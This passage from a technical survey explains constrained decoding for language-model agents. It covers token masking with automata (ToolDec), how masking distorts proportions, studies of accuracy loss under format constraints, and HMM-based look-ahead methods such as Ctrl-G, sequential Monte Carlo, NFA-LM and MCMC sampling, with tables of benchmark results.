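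Collura and colleagues prove that the search returns a legal sequence whenever one exists within the length limit. For a fixed automaton, the time is proportional to the length, beam width and vocabulary size. They don't claim that this sequence is the best. On the flag policy with 1% leaks, this search would always end the run on time, but it might return flags that don't satisfy the formula. That run would be legal but 99 times less probable than the best one.

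### Training a different policy

A company might try to avoid conditioning by training a second policy that produces only legal runs, in the right proportions. Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021) showed in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* that for some distributions no practical autoregressive model can do this, however much data and computation go into training it.

They consider strings that consist of a logical formula followed by an assignment of values to its variables that satisfies it. Each such string has weight (1/3)^(length + 1), and all other strings have weight zero. A short program can compute the weight of any string, since it only has to check whether the assignment satisfies the formula. But an autoregressive model has to give a probability for the first value in the assignment as soon as it has read the formula, and the correct probability depends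 on which assignments satisfy the formula.

That probability can reveal whether any given formula can be satisfied. We add a new first variable to form the combined formula "the new variable is false, or the original formula holds". This always has solutions in which the new variable is false, but it has solutions in which the new variable is true only if the original formula can be satisfied. A correct model therefore gives "true" a positive probability exactly when the original formula has a solution, so a fast and correct model would solve satisfiability.

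A trained model's parameters might already contain useful answers, so Lin and colleagues let them come from any source, including unlimited training. They require only that the number of parameters grow polynomially with the length of the string, because an exponentially large model could store every answer in a table. To allow for arbitrary parameters, they assume that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve NP-complete problems even with a polynomial amount of precomputed help for each input length, which is stronger than the usual conjecture. They also prove that for some distributions the next-symbol probabilities are hard to approximate to within any constant factor, even if every string has positive probability, so this result doesn't depend on exact zeros either.

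Kim and colleagues apply the idea directly to rules. Their original policy writes a random problem followed by a proposed solution, and the rule accepts a run only if the solution is correct. The rule is easy to check, but unless P = NP, no autoregressive policy that calculates each probability in polynomial time can exactly match the original policy's distribution conditioned on acceptance. An exact match does exist for some other combinations of policy and rule, but ordinary fine-tuning wouldn't reach it, because it never reduces the probability of an illegal token to exactly zero.

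### Agents that reason before they act

Lin and colleagues point out that a model can escape their limit by writing intermediate text that isn't part of its output. Many agents do something similar when they reason in writing before each call. But different reasoning can lead to the same calls, so the probability of a sequence of calls is a sum over all the reasoning that could have produced it. Calculating that sum can be intractable even for a single given sequence.

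Hidden steps can make exact search hard even when the model's state is small enough for Viterbi's algorithm. In a latent-variable chain model, each visible label can come from several hidden states. Suppose two hidden paths produce the call sequence SA with probability 0.2 each, and one produces AR with probability 0.3. Viterbi's algorithm finds the most probable path and returns AR, although SA has a total probability of 0.4. *Exact Decoding on Latent Variable Conditional Models is NP-Hard* (Sun, 2014) proves that finding the label sequence with the highest total probability is NP-hard.

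Sun's proof uses the problem of finding a network's largest clique, the largest group of points that are all connected to one another. A label sequence marks each point as chosen or not chosen. The model has a separate set of hidden states for each point, and point i's set can produce a sequence only if i is chosen and every other chosen point is a neighbour of i. All hidden paths have the same probability, so a sequence that chooses exactly the points of a clique of size c has c times that probability. In Sun's example with four points, there are 18 paths and the largest clique has three points, so the most probable label sequence has probability 3/18.

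Sun also observed that trained models of this type put most of their probability on a few hidden paths. An algorithm that lists paths from most to least probable can therefore often stop early, once the remaining paths have too little total probability to change the answer.

### Exact search in trained models

All these hardness results concern the worst case, in which someone has built a hard problem into the model. They don't show that any trained model contains such a problem. They also describe how the work grows as policies and runs get larger, so they don't predict how long a search would take for a particular model and a fixed maximum length. Pachet and Roy suggest that their theorems help explain why language models often miss an exact syllable count by one. These errors are weak evidence of computational hardness, because a model that counts badly would make the same mistake.

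*On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) describes an exact search for trained translation models. The search relies on the fact that extending a partial translation never raises its probability. It starts with the probability of a translation found by beam search, explores the possible translations one branch at a time, and abandons a branch when its probability falls below that of the best complete translation so far. This guarantees that the result is the model's most probable output. Stahlberg and Byrne tested the search on translating 2,169 English sentences into German.

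| Search method | Missed the most probable output | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 73.6% | 29.3 |
| Beam of 10 | 57.7% | 30.3 |
| Exact | 0% | 2.1 |

The exact search found the most probable translation of every sentence, but these translations were very poor. For 51.8% of the sentences, the most probable translation was an empty string. Beam search produced usable translations largely because it failed to find the most probable ones.

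*MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) found the same problem in larger models. An exact search on LLaMA-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, showed that its most probable answer was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 prompts. For Alpaca and Guanaco, two versions fine-tuned to follow instructions, the rates were 16% and 7.7%. These models are old, and the figures don't show how often the problem occurs in newer ones.

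Yoshida and colleagues argue that even a perfectly trained model's most probable output can be bad. Suppose an agent gives up immediately in 1% of its runs and divides the other 99% equally among 200 good sequences of calls. Each good sequence has a probability of 0.495%, so giving up is the most probable run, although the agent does something useful 99% of the time. As the number of good sequences grows, each becomes less probable, and a single bad run can more easily be more probable than any of them.

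Rules can remove such bad runs. When Yoshida and colleagues fixed the output length of a translation model and a story-writing model, the most probable outputs were nearly always fluent, as long as the length was sufficient. Stahlberg and Byrne found that the most probable translation of the correct length scored slightly better than beam search (37.9 against 37.0) on the sentences they could test.

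But a fixed length also made the search much slower. It rules out the empty translation, which often has a relatively high probability and so lets the algorithm abandon most branches early. Stahlberg and Byrne gave up on any sentence that took more than a day on one processor, and their comparison at fixed lengths covers only 48.3% of the test set. Yoshida and colleagues limited their search to outputs of at most 12 tokens.

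## ToolDec: blocking illegal tokens one at a time

Exact search over a language model's runs is intractable in general, but masking can keep each call legal with little computation. *Don't Fine-Tune, Decode* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes ToolDec, which uses an automaton to mask illegal tokens as the model writes a tool call. This guarantees that the agent names an existing tool and supplies arguments of the right types. ToolDec has no rules about the order of calls, but a designer can add them to the automaton.

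### From documentation to an automaton

Many tools come with machine-readable documentation that lists each parameter, its type, and whether it is required. ToolDec converts this into an automaton that reads tokens instead of whole calls. In the paper's flight-search example, one part of the automaton accepts only the parameter name "adult", and the next accepts only digits followed by a comma. The automaton can skip optional parameters but not required ones. Zhang and colleagues covered more than 16,000 tools this way.

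The tool names form a tree in which names with the same beginning share a path. The end of each name leads to the automaton for that tool's arguments.

In any state, let V be the set of tokens that have a legal transition. If the model gives token a the probability P(a), masking changes it to

P(a) / Σ P(b), with the sum over all b in V,

if a is in V, and to zero otherwise. Suppose the model has written "2" as the number of adults and gives 0.6 to a comma, 0.2 to another digit and 0.2 to the word "people". The mask removes the word, so the comma gets 0.75 and the digit 0.25. ToolDec computes the set V for every state in advance, and Zhang and colleagues put the extra cost at less than 0.1% of the cost of running the model.

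In one of the paper's examples, a model without ToolDec called "gifs_from_humor_jokes_and_memes", but the tool's name was "search_gifs_from_humor_jokes_and_memes". With the mask, the model can't start a name with "gifs" and has to choose one of the four available tools. It could still choose the wrong one, such as the tool that returns a random joke.

### Results with the models of 2023

The main test used ToolEval, a set of tasks on more than 10,000 public web services. The table gives results for one of its harder subsets. ToolLLM is a model fine-tuned for these tools, and Mistral-7B is a general model. Each model either followed a single path of calls or searched a tree of alternatives. With ToolDec, the syntax error rate was zero in every row.

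| Model | Syntax errors without ToolDec | Tasks answered without ToolDec | Tasks answered with ToolDec |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolLLM, single path | 21% | 30.5% | 47.5% |
| ToolLLM, tree search | 44% | 64.5% | 69% |
| Mistral, single path | 92.5% | 0% | 26% |
| Mistral, tree search | 100% | 0% | 50.5% |

Mistral evidently had some ability to choose the right tools but couldn't write the calls correctly. Removing errors helped less when a model could already recover from them. On a second subset, ToolLLM with tree search made syntax errors in 49% of tasks without ToolDec and in none with it, but the share of tasks answered rose only from 58% to 59%.

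"Answered" means the model reached an answer, right or wrong, within the step limit. Zhang and colleagues also had an automatic judge compare the answers with ChatGPT's. On the second subset, the judge preferred Mistral's in 53% of tasks, although Mistral on a single path answered only 32% of them. The judge must have preferred some runs that produced no answer, so it is a doubtful measure of quality.

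Masking also avoids the weaker maths performance that was a side effect of fine-tuning. ToolLLM, which is fine-tuned for tool use, solved 1.2% of a set of school maths problems, while Llama-2-chat, a general model of the same size, solved 23.1%. With ToolDec, Llama-2-chat also did slightly better than the unmasked ToolLLM on the tool tasks.

### Masking in current software

Masking is now a standard feature of the software that runs language models. Li, Zhang and Lv (2026), in *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs*, describe how it works in SGLang and vLLM, two widely used programs for serving open models. The user supplies a schema for JSON, a text format that puts named fields in curly brackets. An engine such as XGrammar or Outlines compiles the schema into an automaton and uses it to mask the model's tokens at every step.

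OpenAI offers the same feature under the name "structured outputs". In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) could impose grammars for several formats on OpenAI's models, but only JSON on the Anthropic and xAI models they tested.

These products mostly control the form of an answer. In *The control layer for AI*, Louf claims that the masking software made by his company, .txt, can do more. In his example, a coding agent can't generate a call to commit a file unless the tests have passed for that file. This rule sets the order of the calls and requires their arguments to match. Louf gives no measurements of how well the system works.

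### Adding the order of calls

In plain ToolDec, every tool is available again after each call. To require authentication at some point before any refund, a designer can combine ToolDec's automaton with the two-state automaton for that rule. The combined automaton has two copies of the tree of tool names, one for before authentication and one for after. Only the second copy has a path that spells the refund tool's name, and the harness switches to it when the authentication tool returns success.

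Removing only part of the name can create a dead end. Suppose the refund tool is called "issue_refund", the model writes it as the two tokens "issue_" and "refund", and no other tool's name starts with "issue_". If the designer deletes only the transition for "refund", the model can still write "issue_". It then has no legal next token, so the masking formula divides by zero.

Dead ends between calls can be harder to notice. In an earlier example, a run had to contain a refund, each refund had to come directly after an authentication, and only one authentication was allowed. After AS (authenticate, search), the mask blocks another authentication, a refund and ending the run. Only searching is still legal, so the agent keeps searching until something stops it.

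The remedy is to work backwards from the legal endings, as described earlier, and remove all dead-end states before using the automaton. *An introduction to finite automata and their connection to logic* (2010) treats this removal as part of trimming, which also removes states that no run can reach and leaves the set of legal sequences unchanged. In the first example, trimming removes the state after "issue_", so the model can't write that token. In the second, it removes the search after the authentication and leaves the refund as the only legal next call.

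*Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference* (2026) states that masking with a trimmed automaton keeps every prefix completable. Each permitted token leads to a state from which the run can still end legally, so the run can always end there or continue with another legal token.

Tokens don't always match the automaton's boundaries. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (Li, Rahili and Zhao, 2025) gives the example of "({", which can be a single token even though the round bracket belongs to one part of a program and the curly bracket to the next. To build the mask, the decoder has to run the automaton through every character of a token, or it may accept one that starts legally but ends illegally.

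Even if every tool works, the agent may never complete a sequence of calls that has a legal completion. To enforce "close every opened file", the mask can stop the agent from ending the run while a file is open, but the agent may keep reading files until it reaches its token limit, without closing the open one.

### What masking does to the proportions

Suppose an agent makes two calls, and the only rule is that the second must be a refund (R). The policy's first call is a search (S) with probability 0.9 or an authentication (A) with probability 0.1. Its second call is a refund with probability 0.05 after S and 0.95 after A.

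| Run | Policy's own probability | With masking | With exact conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SR | 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 | 90% | 32% |
| AR | 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095 | 10% | 68% |

Both opening calls can lead to a legal ending, so the mask leaves their probabilities at 90% for a search and 10% for an authentication. It then forces the second call to be a refund. Exact conditioning instead opens with an authentication in 68% of runs (0.095 / 0.14), because a refund is 19 times as likely after an authentication as after a search.

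Trimming can't prevent this distortion, because neither S nor A leads to a dead end. The masked agent issues a refund in 90% of its runs, in a situation where the unmasked policy would do so only 5% of the time. Ctrl-G and its successors reduce the distortion by estimating the chance that a sequence will still end legally. Agent-C checks whole calls with a logic solver and can go back and replace them.

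The distortion is small when the policy would usually obey the rule anyway. If the chance of a refund after S were 0.90 instead of 0.05, 89.5% of runs would start with S under exact conditioning, almost the same as under masking.

### Do constraints make answers worse?

Many engineers suspect that requiring a fixed format makes models less accurate, partly because a 2024 study by Tam and colleagues found this effect. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues later found mistakes in that study's prompts (*Thinking Before Constraining*, 2026). For one puzzle, some prompts listed seven possible answers but told the model to choose from four. The early evidence is therefore weaker than it seemed, but newer experiments also find lower accuracy.

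Lee and colleagues separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. They gave six open models questions in maths, science and logic. Asking for a format in the prompt lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it with a mask lowered accuracy by another 1.6. Three newer commercial models lost little or no accuracy when asked for a format, but one of them, GPT-5.4-nano, lost 59 points in maths when a mask enforced XML. It filled the answer field with legal but useless placeholders, such as a statement that it would solve the problem by algebra.

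*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the opposite pattern. On 200 school maths problems, asking for JSON had little effect or helped, while enforcing it lowered scores by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B. Lee and colleagues also tested Qwen3-8B, but on harder maths problems. Asking for JSON lowered its score by 9.1 points, and the mask lowered it by another 6.5.

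These results show that masking can reduce accuracy, but the effect varies so much between models and tasks that an average can't reliably predict it for a particular agent. Both experiments were run with the models' separate reasoning phase switched off.

Lee and colleagues warn against applying their results to tool calls. A format only determines how a model writes its answer, but a grammar for tool calls determines which actions it can take. If the designer leaves the right action out of the grammar, the model can't take it.

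Li, Zhang and Lv found an extreme case of this. They gave agents business tasks that required outside information, such as checking whether a company was legitimate. Six open models called a tool in every run when the final answer could take any form, but never when it had to follow a JSON schema, even if the settings required a call. Some invented search results instead.

There were only five runs per condition, but the cause is mechanical. The mask was active from the first token and required a curly bracket, but the Qwen models among the six begin a tool call with a tag in angle brackets. The schema therefore accidentally blocked all tool calls. (JSON allows angle brackets inside quoted text, but a tool call can't start there. The paper wrongly says they are illegal everywhere in JSON.) Splitting the work into two passes, the first with tools and no schema and the second with the schema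 and no tools, restored the calls in every run. An automaton with paths for both tool calls and the final answer should also work.

### Declining to call a tool

Sometimes a model should call no tool. Janghoon Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, tested whether masking makes models less likely to make that choice. Three small Qwen3 models received 200 queries twice, once with a suitable tool among ten candidates and once without it. When the suitable tool was missing, the correct answer was "None", which the mask always allowed.

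A mask limits which tokens the model may write and also makes the answer shorter. To separate these effects, the study uses the same prompt in three conditions: a free answer of up to 256 tokens, an unmasked answer that stops after one line, and a masked answer on one line.

| Model and query language | Correctly declines: free | One line | Masked | Picks the right tool: free | Masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
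| 0.6B, English | 65.0% | 59.0% | 35.5% | 26.0% | 43.0% |
| 0.6B, Korean | 64.0% | 44.0% | 63.5% | 18.5% | 38.5% |
| 1.7B, English | 77.0% | 74.5% | 50.5% | 33.8% | 45.0% |
| 1.7B, Korean | 73.0% | 61.5% | 48.5% | 30.9% | 41.0% |
| 4B, English | 57.0% | 57.0% | 48.2% | 12.9% | 72.5% |
| 4B, Korean | 58.2% | 57.7% | 59.7% | 6.0% | 68.7% |

Overall, the models were more likely to call a tool with masking than when they answered freely. Masking made them choose the right tool more often in all six cases, but it clearly reduced correct abstentions in four and never clearly increased them.

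In the second row, stopping after one line lowered the score by 20 points and the mask raised it by 19.5. The one-line condition matters because comparing only free and masked answers would have shown almost no effect. The mask helped mostly by making answers readable. Across the study, it turned 698 wrong responses into correct abstentions, and 545 of the original responses had contained no readable answer.

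Like the refund example, these results depend on what the mask removes. Suppose a model gives 50% probability to declining in its own words, 10% to "None" and 40% to tool names. The mask deletes the first option and rescales the rest, so the chance of declining falls from 60% to 20%. In an exploratory analysis, Lee found that the loss of correct abstentions was unrelated to the amount of probability removed below about 48% and rose steeply above that.

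The comparison with free answers covers only three small models from one family, and all the results come from one serving system. The scoring counts an answer as wrong if it names more than one tool, which penalises long explanations and may account for some of the very low scores for free answers. Lee also used plain text completion instead of the chat format these models are meant for. With the chat format, the two larger models declined more accurately. The results therefore don't show how much masking affects current large models, but they show that masking can change a model's decision even when "None" is among the options.

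### Reasoning before the constraints apply

A designer can let the model reason freely and switch the mask on only for the answer. In Nguyen and colleagues' method, the model writes until it would normally stop, and the mask then makes it add a short answer in JSON. The table compares this with requiring JSON from the first token, with a field for reasoning included.

| Task | Model | JSON from the start | Free reasoning first |
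|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | Llama3-8B | 48.9% | 77.9% |
| School maths | Gemma2-9B | 84.2% | 86.9% |
| Joining last letters of words | Llama3-8B | 28.0% | 70.3% |
| Joining last letters of words | Gemma2-9B | 39.0% | 58.4% |
| Tracking swapped objects | Llama3-8B | 15.7% | 39.2% |
| Tracking swapped objects | Gemma2-9B | 50.5% | 50.5% |

The late mask can also improve on free text. In one example, a model correctly worked out that a dancer's partner was Helga but left out the letter for that answer, and the masked ending supplied it. On the task with swapped objects, Llama scored 1% in free text, where software had to search the output for the answer.

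The mask must not start too early, because it can cut the model's reasoning short. When a curly bracket could also switch it on, accuracy in school maths fell by more than 30%.

Lee and colleagues also found that separating reasoning from formatting helps. Letting the model answer freely and then reformat its answer in a second pass significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in two. Switching on the model's own reasoning phase improved accuracy in 43 comparisons and worsened it in 11.

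There is less evidence for tool calls. *When Should Enterprise Policy Decisions Be Learned* (2026) compared stating a decision as a single token with stating it in generated JSON. Without reasoning, the model made 62.9% of the required tool calls with the single token and 50.6% with JSON. With reasoning, it made more than 93% either way. The comparison covers only 89 cases, and the paper cautions that the gap may be specific to how it presented the task.

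A late mask constrains only the output that comes after it starts. *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling* (2026) uses such a mask to label text and notes that a model may run out of tokens while still reasoning and never answer. A model may also skip the reasoning and answer at once. If the software starts the mask only when it detects the end of the reasoning, the whole answer is then unconstrained. In an agent, a refund call in that answer could reach the tool unchecked, so the harness must either ignore calls outside the masked part or put a gate in front of the tools.

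## Ctrl-G and its successors: estimating whether a sequence can still end legally

Masking distorts the proportions of the legal sequences because it ignores how likely each permitted token is to lead to a legal ending. Bayes' rule gives the correction. If x is the text so far and a is a possible next token, then

P(a | x, legal) = P(a | x) × P(legal | x, a) / P(legal | x),

where "legal" means that the complete sequence satisfies every rule. The first factor is the language model's ordinary probability for a. The second, the look-ahead, is the chance that the unrestricted model ends legally after writing a. The denominator is the same for every a, so a sampler can multiply the two factors and rescale the results to add up to 1.

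In the refund example used for masking, the policy opens with a search 90% of the time and an authentication 10% of the time. The look-ahead values are 0.05 for the search and 0.95 for the authentication. Multiplying each probability by its look-ahead value gives 0.045 and 0.095, which rescale to 32% for the search and 68% for the authentication.

Pachet and Roy proved that computing the look-ahead exactly is intractable for language models in general. GeLaTo (2023) and its successor Ctrl-G (2024) therefore compute it in a much smaller model that approximates the large one.

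### Borrowing the look-ahead from a small model

The small model is a hidden Markov model (HMM) whose visible symbols are tokens. To train it, researchers sample texts from the language model and adjust the HMM to make those texts as probable as possible. This step, called distillation, uses no rules, so the same HMM can later be used with any rule.

An HMM's future depends only on its hidden state, and an automaton's future depends only on its own state and the tokens to come, so the product construction works for the pair. Let L(t, z, s) be the chance of a legal ending when, after t tokens, the HMM is in hidden state z and the automaton is in state s. At the last position, L is 1 if the run may stop in s and 0 otherwise. The algorithm fills in the earlier values by working backwards:

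L(t, z, s) = Σ over z′ of P(z′ | z) × Σ over a of P(a | z′) × L(t + 1, z′, s after a).

The text doesn't reveal the hidden state, so at each step the algorithm computes the probability of each state and averages L over the states, weighted by those probabilities. Suppose an HMM of customer-service runs has two hidden states, "enquiry" and "return". The probability that the next call is a refund is 0.02 in "enquiry" and 0.98 in "return". If the probability of "return" is 1/32 after a search, the look-ahead is 31/32 × 0.02 + 1/32 × 0.98 = 0.05. If an authentication raises that probability to 31/32, the look-ahead is 0.95.

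For n tokens, m automaton transitions and h hidden states, the work is proportional to n × m × h². With 32 tokens, ten transitions and 32,768 hidden states, this means about 340 billion multiplications. Graphics processors are built for this kind of arithmetic, and the same table of L can be used for every prefix until the rule changes.

### Exact legality, approximate proportions

If a token makes a legal ending impossible, L is zero for every hidden state, so the sampler never picks that token. Every finished sequence is therefore legal. The table also accounts for how many tokens are left, so an agent that must close its files can't keep reading until too few tokens remain to close them.

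The look-ahead is also exact for the HMM, but only approximate for the language model. Only the ratio between the estimates matters, so halving both 0.05 and 0.95 would still give 32% and 68%. Estimates of 0.10 and 0.90 have a different ratio and would give 50% each. If every nonzero estimate were 1, the method would be the same as masking.

A bad estimate can also distort the distribution of runs more than masking does. Suppose the agent's prompt asks for a refund at the end, so the language model issues one 90% of the time after a search. The correct share of runs that open with a search is then 89.5%, and masking gives 90%. An HMM trained on samples written without that prompt may still estimate the probability of a refund after a search as 0.05, which would lower the share to 32%.

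Zhang, Dang and colleagues (2023) recognised a similar problem in *Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation*, the paper that introduced GeLaTo. They justified multiplying the two factors by assuming that satisfying the rule neither helps nor hinders fluency. The assumption fails if the language model has been trained to follow rules stated in its input. For such models, they used a weighted geometric mean of the two models' next-token probabilities and chose the weight by experiment. Designers usually state an agent's rules in its prompt, so the assumption may fail for agents too.

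### From keywords to any finite automaton

GeLaTo could only require certain keywords to appear. Its main test was CommonGen, where a model has to write a sentence using three to five given words, such as "car", "snow" and "drive". GeLaTo used GPT-2-large with an HMM of 4,096 hidden states, and every sentence it produced contained all the keywords. On BLEU, which measures overlap with sentences written by people, GeLaTo scored 29.0 and A*esque, a heuristic search method, scored 28.6. When the language model had also been trained with the keywords in its input, GeLaTo scored 34.1 and A*esque scored 28.2.

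BLEU rose as training made the HMM a closer imitation of GPT-2, which suggests that the quality of the imitation matters. But GeLaTo used beam search and kept the best sentence, so we can't tell from these scores whether the method samples legal sentences in the right proportions.

Two more tests required the keywords to appear in a fixed order. GeLaTo scored 6.6 on restaurant and shop reviews and 5.4 on news, compared with 6.0 and 5.0 for the best competing methods.

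*Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Kung and colleagues, 2024) describes Ctrl-G, which uses the recursion above and accepts any rule written as a deterministic automaton. With 32,768 hidden states, Ctrl-G scored 31.5 on CommonGen against GeLaTo's 29.0 for the model trained without keywords, and 34.4 against 34.1 for the model trained with them. It also avoids a weakness of masking. When a sentence had to end with "in the park", a masking program attached the phrase to unrelated text, while Ctrl-G produced "A man and a woman are walking in the park".

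In a test of story editing, Ctrl-G combined TULU2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, with a two-billion-parameter HMM. Human judges rated whether the inserted text was fluent and obeyed rules about phrases and length. Ctrl-G's satisfaction rate was over 30% higher than GPT-4's. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so this result is weak evidence of how current large models would compare.

### Correcting the estimates with sequential Monte Carlo

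The language model's own probabilities can correct the HMM's mistakes. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) does this with sequential Monte Carlo, which builds several sequences in parallel and calls each partial sequence a particle. At every step, the algorithm extends each particle with a token drawn from a proposal distribution, such as the masked model. In the basic version, it weights each particle by the language model's probability for that token divided by the proposal's. It then draws a new set of particles in proportion to the weights, copying some and dropping others.

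Suppose ten particles start the refund example with masking as the proposal. On average, nine open with a search and one with an authentication. The mask then forces a refund, so each particle's weight is the language model's own probability for that refund, which is 0.05 after a search and 0.95 after an authentication. The nine searches have a total weight of 0.45 and the authentication has 0.95. Normalising these weights gives the correct probabilities of 32% for opening with a search and 68% for opening with an authentication.

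With enough particles, the proportions approach the correct ones under any proposal that can produce every legal sequence. But with only ten, there is a 35% chance that none opens with an authentication, and reweighting can't restore an opening that no particle has. A proposal with an accurate look-ahead opens with an authentication 68% of the time, so ten particles will almost always include at least one that does.

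Dang and colleagues compared three proposals. Ordinary masking allows any token that has a legal continuation, however long. GCD also blocks tokens that can't lead to a legal ending within the token limit. P-GCD adds an HMM's look-ahead to GCD. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote a correct database query for 500 questions from the Spider benchmark.

| Particles | Ordinary masking | GCD | P-GCD |
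|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.8% | 59.0% | 56.2% |
| 4 | 65.4% | 66.8% | 67.9% |
| 8 | 67.2% | 69.0% | 69.1% |

HMM guidance made the answers worse with one particle, where nothing corrects the HMM's errors, and was no better than GCD with eight. Differences of one or two points on 500 questions may be due to chance.

In the other main test, xLAM, a model has to choose a function and fill in its arguments, in JSON or a Python-like format. With four particles, about 5% of the JSON outputs under ordinary masking were still illegal, compared with none under GCD or P-GCD. With 16 particles, P-GCD was correct in 71.6% of 1,000 cases and ordinary masking in 69.7%.

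P-GCD made generation 3 to 10 times slower than with no constraints, depending on the size of the HMM, while GCD added only 10% to generation time. Preparing the HMM also took two to five hours on a GPU. For checking formats, GCD gives much of the benefit with far less computation. The look-ahead should matter more for a rule the model seldom follows unconstrained, as in the refund example.

### Why some rules need nondeterministic automata

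Ctrl-G requires a deterministic automaton. Its recursion adds up probabilities, and with a nondeterministic automaton it would count a sequence's probability once for each path that accepts the sequence.

In the usual conversion to a deterministic automaton, each new state stands for the set of states the original could be in after the calls so far. An automaton with m states has 2ᵐ possible sets, and for some rules most of them are necessary.

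Suppose the tenth call from the end of a run must be a backup. A nondeterministic automaton can check this with 11 states. At each backup, it can either stay in its start state or begin counting the nine calls that must follow. A deterministic automaton has only one possible move for each call, so it has to record which of the last ten calls were backups. It needs a separate state for each of the 1,024 possibilities. For example, if two histories differ in the fourth-latest call, adding the same six calls to both makes that call the tenth from the end, so one run is legal and the other isn't. If the rule applies to the thirtieth call from the end, the nondeterministic automaton needs 31 states and the deterministic one needs about a billion.

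Rules about arguments can cause the same growth. Dang and colleagues consider a function with arguments x₁ to xₙ followed by y₁ to yₙ, where a call must include at least one matching pair. A deterministic automaton has to record which x arguments appeared, while a nondeterministic one can guess a pair at the start and check only that pair. For their database queries, the nondeterministic automaton had about 32,000 states, and the computer ran out of memory while building the deterministic one.

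P-GCD can use nondeterministic automata directly. Its proposal then favours sequences with several accepting paths, but the weights correct for this.

Finite automata cannot express some nested rules, such as one requiring an agent to close any number of files in the reverse of the order in which it opened them. *Tractable Hierarchical Control of Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) extends the HMM look-ahead to deterministic automata with a stack, a form of memory that lets them handle such rules.

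### NFA-LM: an estimate with a known error

Computing the look-ahead exactly for a nondeterministic automaton is #P-complete, even in an HMM, but a fast randomised algorithm can approximate it. *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs* (Sun and Meel, 2026) uses this approximation in a system called NFA-LM.

NFA-LM works backwards from the end of the sequence. For each pair of automaton state and hidden state, it stores a random sample of legal endings and uses the sample to estimate their total probability. When it extends the endings by one token, it can reach the same ending through several successor states. To count each ending once, it puts the states in a fixed order and keeps an ending only if it came through the first state in that order that can accept it. It repeats the procedure and takes the median estimate to guard against unlucky samples.

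The user chooses a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, every estimate along a given sequence is within a factor of 1 ± ε of the HMM's exact value, and the running time is polynomial. The bound for complete sequences is much looser. Sun and Meel prove that the probability of any set of n-token sequences differs by at most nε from what the HMM's exact values would give. They tested sequences of up to 64 tokens with ε = 0.1. At 64 tokens the bound is 6.4, which guarantees nothing because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1.

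In practice, the errors were much smaller. Exact values could be computed for 232 of 500 test cases, and the largest relative error among these was about 0.3%. If the error never exceeded that, the bound for 64 tokens would be about 0.2.

Sun and Meel adapted CommonGen to ten types of rule that are hard for deterministic automata, such as requiring at least one of the keywords to occur exactly once. The table gives their results for Gemma-4-E2B with an HMM of 128 hidden states. GPT-5.6 Luna rated the quality of the legal outputs from 1 to 4.

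| Method | Legal outputs | Average time | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 45.4% | 1.0 s | 2.70 |
| Masking (XGrammar) | 100% | 2.5 s | 1.84 |
| Ctrl-G | 43.4% | 155.6 s | 2.71 |
| NFA-LM | 100% | 28.5 s | 2.48 |

Ctrl-G failed when it ran out of memory or reached the 256-second limit, mostly on rules with large automata. Its quality score therefore covers a different and probably easier set of cases than NFA-LM's. Comparing NFA-LM with masking is fairer because both methods completed all 500 cases. In one case, the word "uses" had to appear before and after "and". The masked model finished its sentence, wrote "end" dozens of times, and only then added "and uses". NFA-LM put both occurrences of "uses" into a natural sentence.

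GPT-5.6 Luna, a much stronger model, satisfied only 61.2% of the rules without enforcement, so the problem isn't limited to small models. Sun and Meel did not compare NFA-LM with P-GCD, which also accepts nondeterministic automata. They acknowledge that their bounds don't cover the difference between the HMM and the language model.

### Revising a legal output step by step

Markov chain Monte Carlo needs no HMM. In the version by Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, the sampler generates a legal output with masking and then revises it repeatedly. In each step, it cuts the output at some point, generates a new ending with masking, and accepts the result with probability

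min(1, [P(new) × q(old | new)] / [P(old) × q(new | old)]).

P is the language model's probability for the whole output, and q is the probability of proposing one output from the other. The unknown total probability of all legal outputs cancels from the numerator and denominator.

Suppose the sampler proposes a completely new output at each step. In the refund example, it always accepts a change from a run that opens with a search to one that opens with an authentication, but it accepts the reverse change only 5% of the time. The share of runs that open with a search falls from 90% to 81% after one step and 44% after ten, and approaches the correct 32% with further steps. Every intermediate output is legal, so a user can stop at any time, though stopping earlier makes the proportions less accurate.

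Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues tested the method with Llama-3.1-8B on 30 program synthesis problems and six grammatical parsing problems, using KL divergence to measure the distance from the correct proportions. After ten steps, the KL divergence for the version that starts again each time was, on average, about a fifth of that for masking.

They also generated test files for SQLite, a database program, as starting points for a tool that looks for bugs by varying its inputs. Only 2 of 500 unrestricted outputs were valid files, so rejection sampling was impractical. In one hour, the tool reached 33.7% of the program's branches from files made with ten revision steps and 28.3% from files made with masking. However, among the three versions of the sampler, those that came closer to the correct proportions covered fewer branches, so the gain may have come from some other kind of variety in the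 files.

The proportions approach the correct ones as the number of steps grows, but there is no general guarantee that a practical number is enough. The same is true of sequential Monte Carlo as the number of particles grows. NFA-LM has a guaranteed running time, but it approximates the proportions implied by the HMM, which may differ from the language model's own.

### When tool results interrupt the text

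None of these five studies tested rules about the order of an agent's tool calls. GeLaTo's ordered keywords and xLAM's function calls come closest, but the keywords are words in a text, and the function-call tests check the form and content of an answer without executing anything.

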